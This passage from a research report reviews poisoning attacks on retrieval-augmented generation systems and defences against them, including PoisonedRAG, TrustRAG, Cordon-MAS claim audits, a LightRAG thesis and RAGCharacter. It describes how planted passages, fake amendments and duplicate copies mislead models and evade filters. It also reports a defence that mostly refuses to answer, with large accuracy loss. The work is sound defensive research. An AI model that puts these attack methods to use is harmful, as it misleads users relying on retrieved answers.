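| Contriever, Llama-3.1-70B | 18 of 311 | 14 | 0 |

In most of the successes, the planted passage produced the false answer on its own, so these were not real combinations. Retrieval was one obstacle, since the retriever in the first set-up returned both passages for only 149 questions. The seven strict cases are about 5% of those. The larger model had no strict cases, although an ordinary PoisonedRAG attack with one passage per question still produced the attacker's answer on 57 of 100 HotpotQA questions. Dahal and Xiong present the probe as a way to study how models combine evidence, not as a stronger attack.

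They also tested defences on the first set-up. A version of RobustRAG stopped six of the seven strict cases, as expected of a defence that never processes two passages together. But a version of TrustRAG and a simple instruction to be cautious about unreliable evidence also stopped six each, so the result doesn't show that RobustRAG worked because it kept the passages separate.

TrustRAG removed the attacker's answer from 10 of the 27 outputs that contained it but, as a side effect, introduced it into 20 others, raising the total to 37. These counts come from string matching, so some of the 20 may have mentioned the answer only to reject it.

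Nobody has yet run the probe on a claim-level audit. In the town-hall example, the extractor might drop the false date because the question is about the bridge, and the attack would fail by accident. If it kept both claims and no other document confirmed either, both would have a risk score of 1, and the audit would withhold the true claim along with the planted one. The user would probably get no answer, which is safer than a false date but still lets an attacker prevent the question from being answered.

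### Authorship, style and duplication

The auditor in Cordon-MAS can read only the claim cards, not the original documents. Its prompt lists sensational language as a possible sign of a planted claim, but the extractor is supposed to remove such language before the auditor sees the cards.

The source field contains a document number, not a publisher. Two pages from the same website, or two nearly identical pages, have different numbers and can therefore support each other's claims. A filter that removes near-duplicates, like the one in GuardRAG, compares whole texts, so it would have to run before extraction.

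Cards could carry more information, such as the publisher, the publication date, whether the document has a valid signature, and which other documents are near-copies. The indexing system would have to fill in or verify these fields, because an attacker can put a false author or date in the text.

Copying the original sentence onto the card would restore the lost conditions and hedges, but it would be riskier because it would give the writing model the attacker's wording, which Cordon-MAS was built to prevent. The extractor already copies wording from the documents into the cards, although Yu and colleagues describe the writing model as completely separated from the documents' text. A short object leaves an attacker much less room than a whole page does, but it still lets some of their text through.

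### A graph whose descriptions have no source

The master's thesis *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026) shows what can happen when a system loses track of where text came from. It tests LightRAG, an open-source system that answers from both text passages and a graph. To build the graph, LightRAG extracts entities and the relations between them from the documents and writes a description of each.

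The experiment used official guidance on UK building regulations and 150 questions about specific requirements. An attack counted as successful if the answer contained the attacker's value, omitted the correct one and was not a refusal. With five planted passages per question, 33 of the 150 attacks succeeded. Attacks on the graph's relations succeeded 22 times.

The defence had three layers, each of which judged a different unit of information:

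| Layer | What it judges | How |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Passages of text | Withholds passages from documents that are not on an approved list |
| Graph | Relations between entities | Compares them with a table of facts from the official text |
| Generation | Sentences in the answer | Uses NLI to compare each with the evidence it cites |

The graph layer's table is more precise than a Cordon-MAS card. Each entry has a subject, a relation, a comparator, a value and a unit, so it can distinguish "at least 900 mm" from "900 mm". In a safety rule, losing "at least" would turn a minimum into an exact measurement.

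No layer checked the graph's descriptions, which have no record of their source documents. When He left a genuine amendment off the approved list, the retrieval layer withheld its passages, but the amendment's wording still reached the model through the graph descriptions in 14 of the 16 cases He could measure. Accuracy did not measurably fall, so the leak was useful here, but the poison reached the model the same way. A claim-level system would have the same weakness if it merged or summarised claims without recording their sources.

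The generation layer stopped attacks mainly by refusing to answer. Every version of the defence that included it refused 69% to 80% of poisoned questions, and clean accuracy fell by up to 74 percentage points. In the main experiment, the NLI classifier returned only neutral verdicts, meaning that it found the evidence neither confirmed nor contradicted the answer. Small units make such refusals more likely when the support for a true sentence is spread over several passages, though He's results do not show how often this was the cause.

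Checking a value separately from its context also missed some falsehoods. In a smaller test, He planted notices of nonexistent regulatory amendments. The model repeated them in all 18 answers. The scoring often marked those answers correct because they contained the right value, even though they would have misled an engineer about which rule it came from.

Filtering by approved source did better on clean questions, with no measurable loss of accuracy in the version He used. A version that handled the graph differently lost 32 points. These results come from one model and one carefully chosen collection of documents, and the open web has no comparable list of approved sources.

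### What smaller units preserve

Cutting documents into claims does let an audit reject the false date in a document and keep its nine true statements, as in the earlier comparison with whole-document methods. The audit can also show a reviewer what it rejected. Cordon-MAS gives each claim a number, a source document and a risk score, and its answers cite the claims they use. A reviewer who finds that the system has withheld a true date can trace the decision to one card. If a filter discards the whole document, the reviewer has to work out which statement caused the problem.

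Neither Yu and colleagues nor Eletter and colleagues report how many true statements their systems saved from partly false documents. They measure only the final answers.

*Needle-in-RAG* argues for even smaller units. Operators usually index long passages, so deleting a poisoned one can also delete useful knowledge. The paper's system, RAGCharacter, looks for the exact characters responsible for a bad answer. It runs only after a user or a monitoring system has flagged the answer, so it doesn't protect the first user who receives it.

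RAGCharacter saves the prompt, the answer and the position of every retrieved passage. To investigate a flagged answer, it first hides the answer's text in the highest-ranked passage that contains it and runs the model again. If the bad answer persists, RAGCharacter hides up to five passages one at a time and selects the one with the greatest effect. It does the same with that passage's sentences and phrases, then keeps halving the most influential phrase to find the shortest piece of text that affects the answer.

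The paper gives the example of a model asked for the capital of Australia. One passage correctly names Canberra, a second notes that Sydney is the largest city but not the capital, and a planted third names Sydney as the capital. The model answers "Sydney". If the passages rank in that order, RAGCharacter first hides "Sydney" in the second passage. That should not change the answer, so the search continues until it finds the planted sentence. A simple search for the word "Sydney" would have identified the second passage as the source of the error, even though it correctly states that Sydney is not the capital. A careless extractor would similarly turn that passage into support for the false claim.

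Hiding text one piece at a time has the same weakness as leave-one-out, but RAGCharacter partly avoids it. If two planted documents both give 1947, their scores tie. RAGCharacter breaks the tie by retrieval rank, keeps the selected text hidden and searches again, which exposes the second document. By default it runs at most three rounds, so a fourth copy could preserve the false answer.

Measuring success is also harder with small units. Suppose the planted text is "The bridge opened in 1947", which has 25 characters including spaces, and RAGCharacter marks only "1947". The paper's "character false-positive rate", the share of marked characters that are not part of the poison, is zero. (This is different from the false-rejection rate used elsewhere in this report.) But the overlap score is only 4/25, or 16%, because the other 21 characters are unmarked. Marking just the year may be enough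 to stop the attack, but it leaves a sentence that makes no sense.

A claim-level audit could adopt RAGCharacter's record of positions without its search. If each card stored where its claim appeared in the document, a reviewer could open the original sentence and the surrounding sentences, while the writing model still received only the card. In the guidebook example, the reviewer would see the word "wrongly" that the extractor had dropped.
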